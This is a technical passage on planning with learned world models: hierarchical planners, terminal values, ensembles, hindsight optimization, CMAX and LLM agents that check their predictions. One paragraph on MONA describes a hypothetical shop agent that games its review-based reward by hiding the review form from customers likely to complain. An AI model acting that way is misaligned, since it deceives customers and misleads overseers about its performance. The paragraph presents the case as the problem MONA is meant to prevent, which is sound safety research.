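Links between recordings can introduce new errors, because two frames may look similar without any action leading from one to the other. On Push-T, a typical link of this kind moved the block by 22 pixels without a recorded push. For goals 150 steps away, the planner succeeded 30% of the time when it used these links freely, and 71% when it counted each one as three ordinary links, so that paths mostly followed real recordings. The usual planner succeeded 5% of the time. A map of old recordings also can't provide a route that nobody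 recorded.

The same work found a fault in the distance score that closer targets happen to fix. In nine Meta-World tasks, moving only the robot's hand by 5 cm raised the score 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving the object just outside its target. A planner could therefore get a good score by copying the arm's final pose and ignoring the object. Even with exact simulation, it solved none of 72 episodes. When the planner instead aimed at a frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration, it solved 65 of them using the same distance score, because an arm that follows the recorded poses moves the object along the way.

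### Planning at two timescales

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) has a second world model generate the subgoals. This high-level model predicts the result of a macro-action, a short list of numbers that summarizes a whole stretch of movement. One decision then takes three steps:

1. The high-level planner searches for a sequence of macro-actions whose final predicted state is closest to the goal image.
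2. The first state predicted along that sequence becomes the subgoal.
3. The low-level planner uses an ordinary world model to search for actions that reach the subgoal.

Both planners replan from each new observation. Macro-actions, like SimuRA's high-level actions, let the model cover a long stretch of the task in a few predictions.

Picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere requires a detour for a real robot arm, because the hand has to go to the cup first. The low-level planner alone never succeeded in 50 trials, while the two planners together succeeded in 70%. For a box, success rose from 0% to 60%, and for drawers from 30% to 70%. On Push-T, using both planners raised success only from 84% to 89% when the goal was 25 steps away, but from 17% to 61% when it was 75 steps away.

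The failures on the real arm came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses, probably because coarse subgoals lose details that the low-level planner needs. A predicted subgoal may also be impossible to reach. The high-level planner can exploit its own model's errors, and macro-actions have no natural limits, so the search could settle on numbers that don't correspond to any real movement. The planner searches only within the range of macro-actions that occurred in training, which makes this less likely.

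### Estimating what comes after the rollout

A terminal value changes a plan's score instead of its target. It can raise the score of a plan that reaches the voucher page if good purchases have followed voucher pages in the past, even when the purchase lies beyond the horizon.

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, introduced a planner of this kind, LOOP, and a bound on how much it can lose. Let η* be the return of the best possible policy and η_H the return of the planner. The bound depends on these quantities:

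- ε_m is the model's error, again in total variation distance, but now at its worst over all states and actions.
- ε_v is the value error, the largest gap in any state between the estimated value and the true value under the best policy.
- ε_p is the search error, the amount by which the plan falls short of the best plan under the planner's own score.
- r_max is the largest reward for one step, and V_max is the largest value that the estimate can take.

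The bound is

η* − η_H ≤ 2/(1 − γ^H) × [C + ε_p/2 + γ^H ε_v]

where C = ε_m × [r_max Σ_t t γ^t + γ^H H V_max], and the sum runs over t from 0 to H − 1. A planner without a terminal value is the special case in which the estimate is 0 everywhere. Its value error is then as large as the best true value, which can make the bound very loose.

If V_max is r_max/(1 − γ), the most that any policy can earn, the horizon cancels out of the model term:

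η* − η_H ≤ 2γ r_max ε_m/(1 − γ)² + ε_p/(1 − γ^H) + 2γ^H ε_v/(1 − γ^H)

In this form, a longer rollout reduces the effect of value error, as it did for Neubay, without increasing the effect of model error. This is because a wrong last state can distort the terminal value as much as a series of wrong states can distort the predicted rewards. With γ = 0.99, one point of value error can reduce performance by up to 198 points at a horizon of one step, 19 at ten steps and 3 at fifty.

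Sikchi and colleagues interpret their bound as a trade-off between model error and value error, where lookahead helps when the value error dominates. In the simplified form of the bound, this trade-off helps more in deciding whether to use the model at all than in choosing a rollout length. Longer rollouts still make action sequences harder to search and are likely to increase ε_p. If V_max is lower than the general maximum, the model term can also grow with H. The bound guarantees very little numerically, since at γ = 0.99 a model error just above 0.005 already permits a loss larger than the highest possible return.

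The experiments give better support for terminal values. On simulated robots, a planner with LOOP's horizon but no terminal value performed poorly. In another test, a simulated car had to drive around a circle, which it could do best by drifting. LOOP learned to drift, while planners without a terminal value did not, because the benefit of drifting came beyond their horizon.

LOOP also had a problem because its value estimates belong to a policy network, while a planner chooses the real actions. The planner may take the agent to states that the policy would avoid, and the estimates it uses there are poor. Sikchi and colleagues therefore keep the planner's actions close to the policy's. Without that restriction, LOOP learned badly on a two-legged robot.

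*TD-MPC2*, by Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), applies the same idea in a latent space. Its model learns to predict latent states, rewards and values without reconstructing images. The planner takes some of its candidate sequences from a learned policy. Like RAVL, the agent trains several value networks to limit overestimation, but each training target uses the lower estimate of two networks picked at random from five. Using the same settings for every task, it did better than earlier methods across 104 simulated control tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, though reliability in deployment is still an open problem.

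### Exploiting a learned value

A terminal value that is too high can mislead a planner, just as the critic's values misled policies at edge-of-reach states. An agent that overestimates the value of voucher pages may open one after another, even though its world model predicts each page correctly.

Hu and Xu (2026), in *VPFlow*, report a result that looks like such exploitation. Their agent learns from fixed recordings to reach any given goal. If a recording took d steps from some state to a goal, the training target for that state's value is

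−(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ)

which is minus the number of steps, with later steps counting for less. The world model trains only on these targets. Its predicted latent state doesn't have to match the real one, as long as it has the right value. The agent also has a policy that turns random noise into action sequences resembling the recorded ones.

The table compares ways of using the trained system, averaged over 30 sets of recordings.

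| Search method | Success |
|---|---|
| No search, policy acts directly | 28.0% |
| CEM over actions | 10.0% |
| CEM over the policy's noise | 40.2% |
| VPFlow's own search over the noise | 52.1% |

Searching over actions made the agent perform much worse than it did without planning. Hu and Xu attribute this to actions unlike those in the recordings, for which the predicted gain in value was unreliable and easy to exploit. Planning helped when the search varied only the noise, so that every candidate was a sequence the policy could produce.

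The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Comparing the predicted progress of the chosen plans with their actual progress would test it better. One training target shapes both the value and the world model, so it is also hard to tell which was at fault. An agent using this kind of model also lacks a safeguard, because it can't check its predictions by comparing predicted latent states with observed ones if the two were never meant to match.

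Learned values can also lose their ability to separate distant options. In the formula above, being one step closer to the goal raises the value by γ^(d−1). With γ = 0.99, that is 0.91 points at ten steps from the goal but only 0.007 at 500 steps. At 500 steps, an error too small to matter near the goal could reverse the order of two plans. The target also counts the steps the recorded agent took, so a state near the goal gets a low value if the agent wandered before reaching the goal.

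An overseer can supply the foresight instead of a learned value. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, which includes the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which a perfect world model would not eliminate. Suppose a shop rewards its agent for good reviews, and the agent learns to hide the review form from customers who are likely to complain. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the early preparations once the reviews improved. Under *MONA*, the preparations earn nothing extra unless the overseer approves of them when they happen. The agent may still find a single action that wins undeserved approval, which the paper describes as an easier problem to address. The agent also has no incentive to pursue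 a good long-term plan if the overseer can't see the point of the first step.

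## Scoring each plan over several imagined futures

If a world model's predictions vary, a plan's score from a single imagined future depends partly on chance. For example, a language model may include a button in one description of the next page and omit it in another. The planner can imagine several futures for the same plan and combine their scores, usually by taking the mean, as WebDreamer does with its rollouts.

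### Random and shared errors

In the kettle case, the model correctly rates plan A at 0.6. Plan B, whose real chance of success is 0.1, scores 0.9 in any imagined future that contains the invented button. Suppose the button appears in a share q of the imagined futures, and plan B scores 0.1 in the rest. Its mean score over many futures is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

This beats plan A's 0.6 when q exceeds 0.625. If the agent imagines only five futures, it picks B when the button appears in at least four of them. The table shows how often the agent picks B.

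| Share of futures with the button (q) | One future | Mean of five | Mean of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 92% | over 99.9% |

At q = 0.3, the error from the button is mainly random and differs between imagined futures of the same action, so averaging nearly removes it. At q = 0.9, most of the error is shared by almost all of the futures, and averaging makes the wrong choice slightly more likely. More futures bring the score closer to the model's average prediction, which helps only if that prediction ranks the plans correctly.

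Most errors are a mixture of the two. If the error in one score has variance σ², and the errors in any two scores have correlation ρ, the error in the mean of n scores has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With ρ = 0.5, five futures reduce the variance to 60% of its original value, and no number of futures can reduce it below 50%.

### Drawing from one model or from several

Imagined futures can differ because the world is random, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, the kettle may sell out at any moment. The futures can also differ because the model has too little data to predict what page three looks like, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

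Repeated draws from one stochastic model reflect randomness in the world. They may reveal little about what the model has failed to learn, because a network that has wrongly learned that the button always exists will include it in every draw. An ensemble also reveals some of these gaps, because its networks tend to disagree where data are scarce.

Suppose the agent has five networks, each with an independent 30% chance of having wrongly learned that the button exists. A network with this error predicts the button in every future. If the agent takes twenty draws from one network, it still picks plan B 30% of the time, because all twenty draws agree. If it takes one draw from each of the five networks, it picks B only 3% of the time. Using five networks doesn't help if they have all learned the same mistake, which could also mislead MACURA.

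### How PETS scores a plan

An influential planner that uses both kinds of sampling is PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling". Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, describe the following procedure:

1. An ensemble of five networks trains on the transitions recorded so far. As in MBPO, each network predicts a spread as well as a mean, so it can represent chance.
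2. CEM proposes action sequences.
3. For each sequence, the planner makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles. At every step, each particle moves to a next state drawn from one network's prediction.
4. The planner adds up the rewards along each particle's path and averages the totals over the 20 particles.
5. The agent executes the first action of the best sequence and replans. After each trial, the networks train on the enlarged data.

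There are two ways to assign particles to networks. In TS1, each particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step, as MBPO's rollouts do. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same network throughout.

In the wind example, suppose the five networks estimate a constant drift of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 per step. After ten steps under TS∞, the particles have drifted by −2 to 2, with a standard deviation of 1.41. Under TS1, uncertainty about a steady wind is simulated as a wind that can change at every step, so positive and negative estimates partly cancel along each path and the standard deviation is 0.45.

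TS∞ also separates chance, measured by the variance among particles that share a network, from ignorance, measured by the variance between the networks' averages. Chua and colleagues point out that this matters for exploration, because an agent that seeks out both kinds of variance may keep returning to something random that it can never learn to predict. PEARL, an algorithm for reducing emissions in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), builds on PETS and explores where the predicted variance is highest. So a planner can use predicted variance either to avoid unfamiliar states or to learn about them.

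### Which parts of PETS mattered

On HalfCheetah, PETS matched the performance of SAC with an eighth of the real experience, and matched that of PPO, another standard algorithm, with 1/125.

Chua and colleagues then varied the world model and the method of imagining futures separately. Among the world models, the ensemble of probabilistic networks did best overall, followed by a single probabilistic network, an ensemble of deterministic networks and a single deterministic network. Representing chance therefore helped more than using several networks.

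The method of imagining futures made much less difference. One alternative passed only the average prediction from each step to the next, without any particles, and in general the more elaborate methods brought only minor improvements. Most of PETS's advantage therefore seems to have come from how the models learned, and not from scoring each plan over 20 particles. (The average prediction still pooled five networks, so this does not show that one network would have been enough.)

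The particles helped more in two other tests. When the researchers added noise to the actions in a pole-balancing task, performance was generally consistent only for ensembles that carried their uncertainty forward. On HalfCheetah, planners without particles performed badly when the horizon was too long, but planners with particles still performed well. Chua and colleagues explain that the particles drift apart over a long rollout, so the mean score depends less and less on the later actions. Sampling several futures can therefore have some of the same effect as a short horizon, by reducing the influence of steps that the model can't predict.

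### The mean, the worst case and a penalty for disagreement

PETS assigns a separate predicted reward to each particle, as *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains. A planner could combine those rewards in other ways, such as taking the lowest one or subtracting a penalty from the mean when the predictions disagree.

Suppose five networks score the kettle plans, four of them predict the invented button, and the penalty is one standard deviation of the five scores.

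| Plan | Scores from five networks | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 from all five | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.9 from four, 0.1 from one | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

Plan B has the higher mean score, but plan A ranks higher under both cautious rules. Suppose a third plan, C, depends on a button that really exists. Four networks include the button in their predictions and one doesn't, so plan C gets the same five scores as plan B. The cautious rules reject C too, although it would succeed with probability 0.9. No rule based only on these scores can accept C and reject B.

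Whether caution helps depends on how often such buttons are real. If they are real in a share p of cases, a plan with these scores succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8p on average, which is better than plan A if p is above 0.625. If four out of five networks predict a button, and such predictions are right 80% of the time, choosing plans by their mean score gives the highest success rate. The cautious rules would then lower that rate from 74% to 60%.

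There are still good reasons for caution. The planner looks for plans with high scores, so the buttons predicted in the plans it picks will be real less often than predicted buttons in general. A failure may also do much more harm than a missed opportunity, for instance if plan B could end in a purchase that the agent can't cancel. A score based only on the probability of success leaves out that harm.

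The worst-case rule gets stricter as the planner imagines more futures. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a disaster in 5% of the futures for a good plan. The chance of at least one disaster is 23% with five futures and 64% with twenty, so more computation makes the agent reject more good plans. A penalty based on the standard deviation does not grow this way, but the designer has to choose its size. In the table, a penalty of 0.4 standard deviations would still leave plan B ahead.

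A penalty on all the variance also discourages actions whose risks the model has learned well. TS∞ lets the planner penalize just the disagreement between networks, but the networks must still make reasonable predictions in unfamiliar states. Chua and colleagues found that a network's predicted variance could collapse to zero or become enormous outside its training data, so they had to keep it within the range seen in training.

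None of these rules corrects an error that all the networks share. If all five predict the button, plan B's mean, worst case and penalized score are all 0.9.

### Why one plan must face all the futures

A planner can consider several imagined futures and still be too optimistic. Suppose a flash sale has two unmarked boxes, one of which contains the kettle, and the agent may open only one. The agent's real chance of getting the kettle this way is 0.5, so plan A is better at 0.6. The world model is perfect and puts the kettle in the left box in half of its imagined futures.

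If the planner makes a separate plan for each future, it opens the left box when the kettle is on the left and the right box when the kettle is on the right. Each plan succeeds in its own future, so entering the sale scores 1.0 and the agent chooses it over plan A. But the agent won't know which future it is in when it has to pick a box. If the planner instead scores "open the left box" over all the futures, it gets the correct score, 0.5.

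Planning separately for each future is called hindsight optimization. Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight*, used it in a planner that did better than several others on many problems, but they also gave examples where it goes wrong. For each available action, such a planner samples futures in which every random event has a fixed outcome. It solves each one as an ordinary problem without chance and averages the results. In symbols, the action's hindsight score is at least as high as the best score a single plan could get:

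E[max over plans of R(plan, future)] ≥ max over plans of E[R(plan, future)]

Here R is the total reward, every plan begins with the action in question, and E is the average over futures.

Planning separately with each network in an ensemble also lets the search exploit mistakes that only one network makes. Suppose each of five networks wrongly predicts a button on a different page of the shop. Planning with each network separately produces five plans that each score 0.9, so entering the shop appears to be worth 0.9. But each plan scores 0.9 under only one network and, say, 0.1 under the other four, which gives it a mean of 0.26, well below plan A's 0.6.

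Scoring one fixed plan can also be too pessimistic. If the sale page shows which box contains the kettle, the agent can look before choosing and succeed every time, but each fixed plan scores only 0.5. The true value of an action lies between the fixed-plan estimate and the hindsight estimate. In *Hindsight Optimization for Hybrid State and Action MDPs*, Raghavan, Sanner and colleagues choose actions by the hindsight upper bound and show that the same method can also use a lower bound from what they call straight-line plans. Computing the exact value requires searching over policies that respond to each possible observation, which is usually much harder.

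Replanning does not remove the optimism of hindsight optimization. After entering the sale, the agent sees two unmarked boxes and can make a new plan. But if it gave up plan A to get there, its chance is still 0.5.

### Ten learned models against the true dynamics

If an ensemble keeps prediction errors from affecting the planner's choices, planning with it should work about as well as planning with the true dynamics. Shah and Shrestha (2026) compared the two in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, using two classic tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. They used ensembles of ten small latent world models and CEM with 128 action sequences per step.

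They trained one ensemble in the ordinary way and the other with their own method, Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction (RDR). A latent world model's decoder, which turns latent states back into observations, normally learns from latent states at or very near real observations. In a long rollout, it has to decode states that have drifted far from the ones it learned from. RDR therefore decodes whole rollouts during training and penalizes differences between the decoded observations and the real ones. In a separate test on a chaotic equation, RDR extended useful forecasts from 3.87 to 6.97 time units.

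The table shows average returns, where higher is better.

| Task | Planning with true dynamics | Ordinary ensemble | Ensemble with RDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −183.67 | −178.06 | −177.45 |
| Pole on a cart | 151.01 | 157.33 | 158.57 |

Planning with either ensemble worked about as well as planning with the true dynamics. The ensembles scored slightly higher, probably because of chance or the limits of the search, since their predictions can't be better than the true dynamics. The result fits the claim that ensembles protect a planner against model errors, but Shah and Shrestha did not test a single learned model, which might have been good enough for such simple tasks. They describe their control experiments as preliminary.

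In another of their tests, the models shared an error. Their models carry a memory from step to step, and in one version the planner reset this memory at every planning step, which had not happened in training. On the cart task, the return then fell to 140.25 with the ordinary ensemble and 145.77 with the RDR ensemble, both below the return with the true dynamics. Having ten models did not prevent the loss, because the reset affected all of them.

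### When draws from one large model disagree

Training ten copies of a large video or language model is expensive, so planners more often draw repeatedly from one. In principle, those draws could agree on a mistake. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested whether their disagreement is nevertheless a useful warning. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on videos of 200 simulated control tasks, then measured three signals that need no extra training:

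- **Variance between draws.** The model predicts the next latent state several times from the same past and action, starting from different random noise.
- **Instability within a draw.** The model produces each prediction by gradually removing noise, and this signal measures how much its answer changes along the way.
- **Round-trip error.** The model decodes a predicted latent state into an image and encodes the image again. A large difference suggests that the predicted scene is unlike anything the model represents well.

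They divided each signal by the typical amount of motion in the scene, because fast motion raises all three signals even when the model predicts well. On about 9,000 unseen sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with how badly the rollout went. Draws from one model can therefore reflect some of what the model has not learned, as well as randomness in the world, at least for this model and these simulated tasks.

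This correlation shows that predictions tend to be worse when draws disagree, but it doesn't show how often they agree on a false prediction. Hansen and Wang describe a failure in which the model encodes an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from its training data. Every rollout then starts in the wrong maze, and the draws may agree perfectly. In another failure, the action has little effect on the model's predictions. More draws can't correct either failure.

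One could measure the shared part of the error directly by drawing five futures for the same action and comparing them with the real outcome. The squared error of the mean prediction should be about a fifth of a single draw's if the errors are independent and average to zero, and equal to it if the draws share all their error. By the formula above, a ratio of 0.6 would imply a correlation of 0.5.

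Language models also show signs of shared error. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that compares models' answers with a fully specified world, tested a dozen models. The best made few mistakes about what they could observe directly but still had trouble predicting consequences. The models also consistently relied on statements in the environment over their own observations. If a banner reads "in stock" above a page that shows the kettle as sold out, several draws from such a model may all put the kettle in the basket. Since many models share this tendency, drawing from different ones may not help much either.

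Hansen and Wang also used these warnings to choose what data to collect. Their agent executed the imagined trajectories with the largest round-trip error, and the model then trained on the results. This training can correct an error that every draw shares, which averaging can't do. After 50 such trajectories for each of ten new tasks, planning with the model scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.228 when the data came from random actions and 0.362 when it came from experts.

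### Fifteen scores for each action

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) combines several predictions from one large model. Researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter video generator to produce robot actions, the camera images that should follow them, and a value that estimates the chance of success. To plan, the system proposes eight sequences of 50 actions. It predicts three futures for each sequence and estimates the value of each future five times, which gives fifteen scores per sequence.

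The planner combines the scores from the imagined futures with a rule called the majority mean. It first checks whether most scores indicate success or failure, then averages only the scores on the majority side. If ten scores are 0.9 and five are 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.63 and the majority mean is 0.9. This stops a few outliers from distorting the score, but if the plan really does fail a third of the time, the score leaves out that risk.

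In the kettle case, with a score of 0.5 dividing success from failure, the agent would choose plan B under the majority mean if the button appeared in more than half of the futures, and under the ordinary mean only if it appeared in more than 62.5% of them. With five futures and q = 0.3, the agent would choose B 16% of the time under the majority mean and 3% under the ordinary mean.

The fifteen scores also give less information than fifteen independent ones would, because each group of five rates the same imagined future. Suppose again that q = 0.3 and that the values correctly reflect whether the button is there. A majority then requires the button to appear in at least two of the three futures, which happens 22% of the time. With fifteen separate futures, a majority would occur only 5% of the time.

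Planning raised the robot's average score by 12.5 points on two difficult tasks, putting sweets in a bowl and putting a sweet in a resealable bag. The researchers had first retrained the model on 648 real attempts, including failures. The original model had learned only from successful demonstrations and could fail to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the bag's slider. The retrained model predicted this more accurately. The gain therefore reflects better predictions as well as the comparison of several actions. *Cosmos Policy* does not report how much the repeated scoring contributed.

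### The price of more futures

Computation grows with the number of futures per plan, but small models can run many rollouts in parallel. In a comparison of search methods, Chua and colleagues allowed 2,500 candidate sequences per decision. With 20 particles per sequence, that would mean 50,000 rollouts for every real action. They note that a robot may need its next action within 50 milliseconds.

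With a large video model, the delay is much longer. *Cosmos Policy* takes 0.95 seconds on one graphics processor to choose actions without planning and 4.9 seconds on eight processors with planning, which is about 41 times as much processor time. To avoid more computation, the robot executes all 50 actions, which take two seconds, before it plans again. It therefore scores each plan more carefully but observes the results less often, which is a poor trade-off if objects may slip or move in the meantime.

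An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training. Hansen and Wang used 58 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor) to train their single world model, so training five copies separately would take about 290.

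## Checking predictions against what actually happened

If every imagined future includes the same button that doesn't exist on the real page, imagining more futures won't expose the mistake, but visiting the page will. Replanning lets the agent see the real page but doesn't change the model, so the agent also has to compare the page with the model's prediction and change how it plans.

### Making the comparison

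The agent stores the predicted next state before it acts, then measures how much the observed state differs from it. If the difference is small, the agent continues with its plan. If the difference looks like a one-off, such as a cup slipping in the gripper, it replans from where it is. If the model would probably make the same mistake again, the agent can rely less on the model's predictions for similar states and actions, or retrain the model on what happened. Unlike replanning alone, either of these makes the planner less likely to choose the same bad plan later.

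For states made of numbers, the agent can use ordinary distance after putting the numbers on a common scale. Otherwise an error of one degree in a joint counts as much as an error of one metre. Images are harder to compare, because the pixel-by-pixel difference is large when a harmless shadow crosses the scene but tiny when a button is missing. Planners therefore often compare latent states, but this comparison can miss details that the encoder captures poorly. In the Graph Anchors tests, for example, latent distance reflected the robot's hand more than the object.

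Requiring an exact match is too strict for text, because "one kettle in the basket" and "basket: 1 kettle" describe the same state. Turning both descriptions into lists of changes and comparing the lists works better. Jaccard similarity divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. If the model predicts a new basket count, a new total and a confirmation banner, and the real page shows the count, the total and a delivery warning, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. A language model can also judge whether two descriptions agree, but it may get that wrong.

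The agent then needs a threshold for raising an alarm. In the wind example, the model leaves out a steady push of 0.1 per step. If random jolts with a standard deviation of 0.1 also move the agent, it can't tell from a single comparison whether there is a wind. The table shows how often each of three rules raises an alarm.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Without wind (false alarm) | With wind (correct alarm) |
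|---|---|---|
| One difference above 0.1 | 32% | 52% |
| One difference above 0.2 | 5% | 16% |
| Average of 16 differences above 0.05 | 5% | 98% |

An agent can detect a missing button from a single observation, but detecting the wind takes longer. Raising the error threshold for a single step reduces false alarms but misses most cases where the model is actually wrong. Averaging the errors over 16 steps detects the wind reliably because it always pushes the same way, but by then the agent may have finished the task or fallen.

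When outcomes are random, an unexpected one doesn't necessarily mean the model made an error. If a model gives the kettle a 5% chance of selling out, one sellout doesn't make the model wrong, but it probably is wrong if the kettle sells out on every second visit.

### Avoiding transitions that the model got wrong

*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents CMAX, a planner that treats a transition as unreliable as soon as the model mispredicts it, but never corrects the prediction. Vemula and colleagues designed it for models that are too complex to change while a robot is working, and they point out that correcting a model also requires knowing which part of it is wrong.

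The robot tries to reach a goal at the lowest total cost in a world without randomness, where each action costs at most 1. It repeats the following steps:

1. It searches ahead with the model and takes the first action of the best path it finds.
2. It compares the state it reaches with the predicted one.
3. If they differ, it sets the cost of taking that action in that state to |S|, the number of states in the world.

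No path that visits each state at most once can have a total cost above |S|, so the planner tries other routes before it repeats the mistake. An agent at an unmodelled wall therefore has a reason to look for a way round, which replanning alone did not give it. In one experiment, a real robot arm had to carry a dumbbell that its model treated as light. It tried to lift the dumbbell over an obstacle, but its joints reached their limits. CMAX penalized the failed upward moves, and the arm went behind the obstacle instead. This took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light block that it could lift over the top.

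The guarantee rests on an assumption that, at every moment, some path to the goal avoids all the transitions the robot has already found to be wrong. The robot's initial estimates of the remaining cost must also be consistent with one another and never too high. It then reaches the goal in at most |S|² steps. If it can search through all the states before each action, the limit is

|S| × (|X| + 1)

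where |X| is the number of mispredicted transitions. Roughly, the robot can take at most |S| steps between one discovery and the next, and there are only |X| discoveries to make. For a shop with 50 pages and three mispredicted clicks, the two limits are 2,500 and 200 steps.

The assumption fails if the only way to the goal uses a mispredicted transition. This can happen even when the result is better than predicted, because CMAX checks only whether the prediction was right. For example, if a click on "Basket" unexpectedly opens the checkout, CMAX penalizes the click.

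A successor, *CMAX++* (2020), can do without this assumption. Its guarantee instead requires that the model never overestimate the cost of reaching the goal from any state, and allows up to |S|³ steps each time the robot performs the task. The model must therefore be optimistic, even though planners exploit optimism. But the robot discovers that a prediction was too optimistic when it acts on it. If the model is too pessimistic about a good route, the robot may never try it.

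In continuous spaces no prediction is exactly right, so CMAX needs a threshold for how large an error must be to count. It also needs a radius around each such error within which it avoids the same action. A large radius makes the robot avoid moves that the model predicts correctly, while a small one makes it run into the same obstacle in many slightly different places.

Vemula and colleagues tested this in simulation with a gripper that pushed a cube past obstacles missing from its model. CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, and a planner that knew about the obstacles succeeded in 17. Two methods that tried to learn the correct dynamics succeeded in only 3 and 10. Vemula and colleagues attribute these lower success rates to the number of real actions needed to learn the dynamics.

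Avoiding moves that the model has mispredicted works less well when errors are common. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the robot slipped on icy cells that its model left out. With 40% ice, CMAX took 231 steps on average to reach the goal, and Q-learning, which learns action values from real moves, took 1,220. With 80% ice, CMAX took 2,869 steps and Q-learning 996. A planner that corrected its model after each error was slightly faster than CMAX with 40% ice (219 steps) and clearly faster with 80% (2,185), so in a world this simple, fixing the model worked better than avoiding its mistakes.

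### Recording corrections as facts

A language-model agent can store a correction as a sentence. Holt, Luyten and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, introduce LWM-Planner, which extracts short facts from each episode after it ends and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A "predictive-consistency filter" vets the facts, and the agent adds the accepted ones to the prompts it uses to propose actions, simulate their results and estimate the value of the resulting states.

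The kettle case shows why a filter is useful. After plan B fails, the agent might note that page three has no purchase button, or it might conclude that the shop doesn't sell kettles. Either would explain the failure. But if the shop didn't sell kettles, a search for them would find nothing, and the agent's record of the search page shows that it found some.

An earlier version, *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), gives an example with up to four actions at each point and a depth of three, which allows 84 simulated actions per decision. The simulator runs at temperature 0, a setting meant to make its output repeatable. Sampling several futures would therefore repeat an error, but adding a new fact to the prompt can remove it. A fact can also apply to pages the agent has never visited, unlike a penalty on one click.

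Holt and colleagues report that their agent earned higher total rewards than agents without lookahead and agents with search alone. The tests included text versions of the frozen lake and the household tasks in ALFWorld. They claim no formal guarantee. A false fact that passes the filter could do more damage than one bad prediction, because the same fact influences the proposals, the simulation and the values.

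### Comparing two predictions before acting

Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, compare two predictions before the agent acts, when there is no observation to check them against. One prediction comes from the language model that plans, and the other from a small network trained on recorded transitions. The state is a graph of subtasks, each with a status such as pending, completed or failed.

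The language model chooses an action and predicts the resulting graph. The system then computes the Jaccard similarity between the set of subtasks that the language model predicts will change and the set that the network predicts will change. If the similarity is high, the agent goes ahead with the action. If it is moderate, the system treats the action as riskier. If it is low, the language model is given the network's prediction and revises its own prediction or its action.

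This score compares which subtasks change but not what they change into. If the language model predicts that "pay for kettle" will be completed and the network predicts that it will fail, the score is still a perfect 1.

In live tests with GPT-4o-mini on four benchmarks, comparing predictions with what happened cut the share of wrongly predicted statuses from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more tokens. But the agent's success rate was 100% with or without the comparison, so these tests can't show whether it helps an agent finish its task. Most of the evidence that it does comes from a program built to imitate GPT-4o-mini's behaviour, in which success rose from 66.8% for a replanning agent to 83.8% with the comparison. In another live test, on following links in a knowledge graph, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%. About 80% of the predicted statuses in that test were still wrong, so many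 of those errors can't have affected the agent's choices.

The network's accuracy also mattered surprisingly little. In the imitation tests, a network that predicted 69.8% of transitions correctly led to 77.7% success, and one that predicted 99.5% correctly led to 76.9%. The network seems to have needed only to provide a useful check on the other predictor, for instance on which actions were valid. If both predictors make the same mistake, however, their predictions match and the agent goes ahead.

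### Repairing an error that has spread

An agent may notice a mismatch long after the mistake that caused it. The shopping agent might misread the kettle's price on page two, choose a delivery option to fit its budget, and discover at checkout that the total is wrong. Correcting the total would leave the misread price in place.

For such cases, Song and Cai (2027), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, represent a failed run as a graph of decisions and the dependencies between them. Their method, ReCore, looks for a connected group of decisions whose correction would most reduce the growth of errors. It distinguishes errors in states (a wrong price) from errors in dependencies (a decision that uses the price of another kettle). Each kind can cause more of both:

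next state error ≤ L_X × state error + L_A × dependency error + new state errors

next dependency error ≤ M_X × state error + M_A × dependency error + new dependency errors

Over many steps, old errors grow at most by roughly this factor per step:

ρ = ½ [L_X + M_A + √((L_X − M_A)² + 4 L_A M_X)]

If L_X and M_A are both 0.8, each kind of error would shrink by 20% per step on its own. But if L_A and M_X are also both 0.3, ρ is 1.1, and the errors together can grow by 10% per step. Correcting a smaller error that adds to both kinds may therefore be more worthwhile than correcting the largest visible one.

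ReCore starts from a few suspicious decisions and adds neighbours as long as this lowers ρ for the rest of the graph. It then passes only the selected group to a language model for diagnosis. On artificial graphs with injected errors, GPT-4o-mini identified the responsible decision 50% of the time when it was given ReCore's group and 24% of the time when it was given the whole graph. In 80% of 30 recorded failures of multi-agent systems, the group contained the mistaken step.

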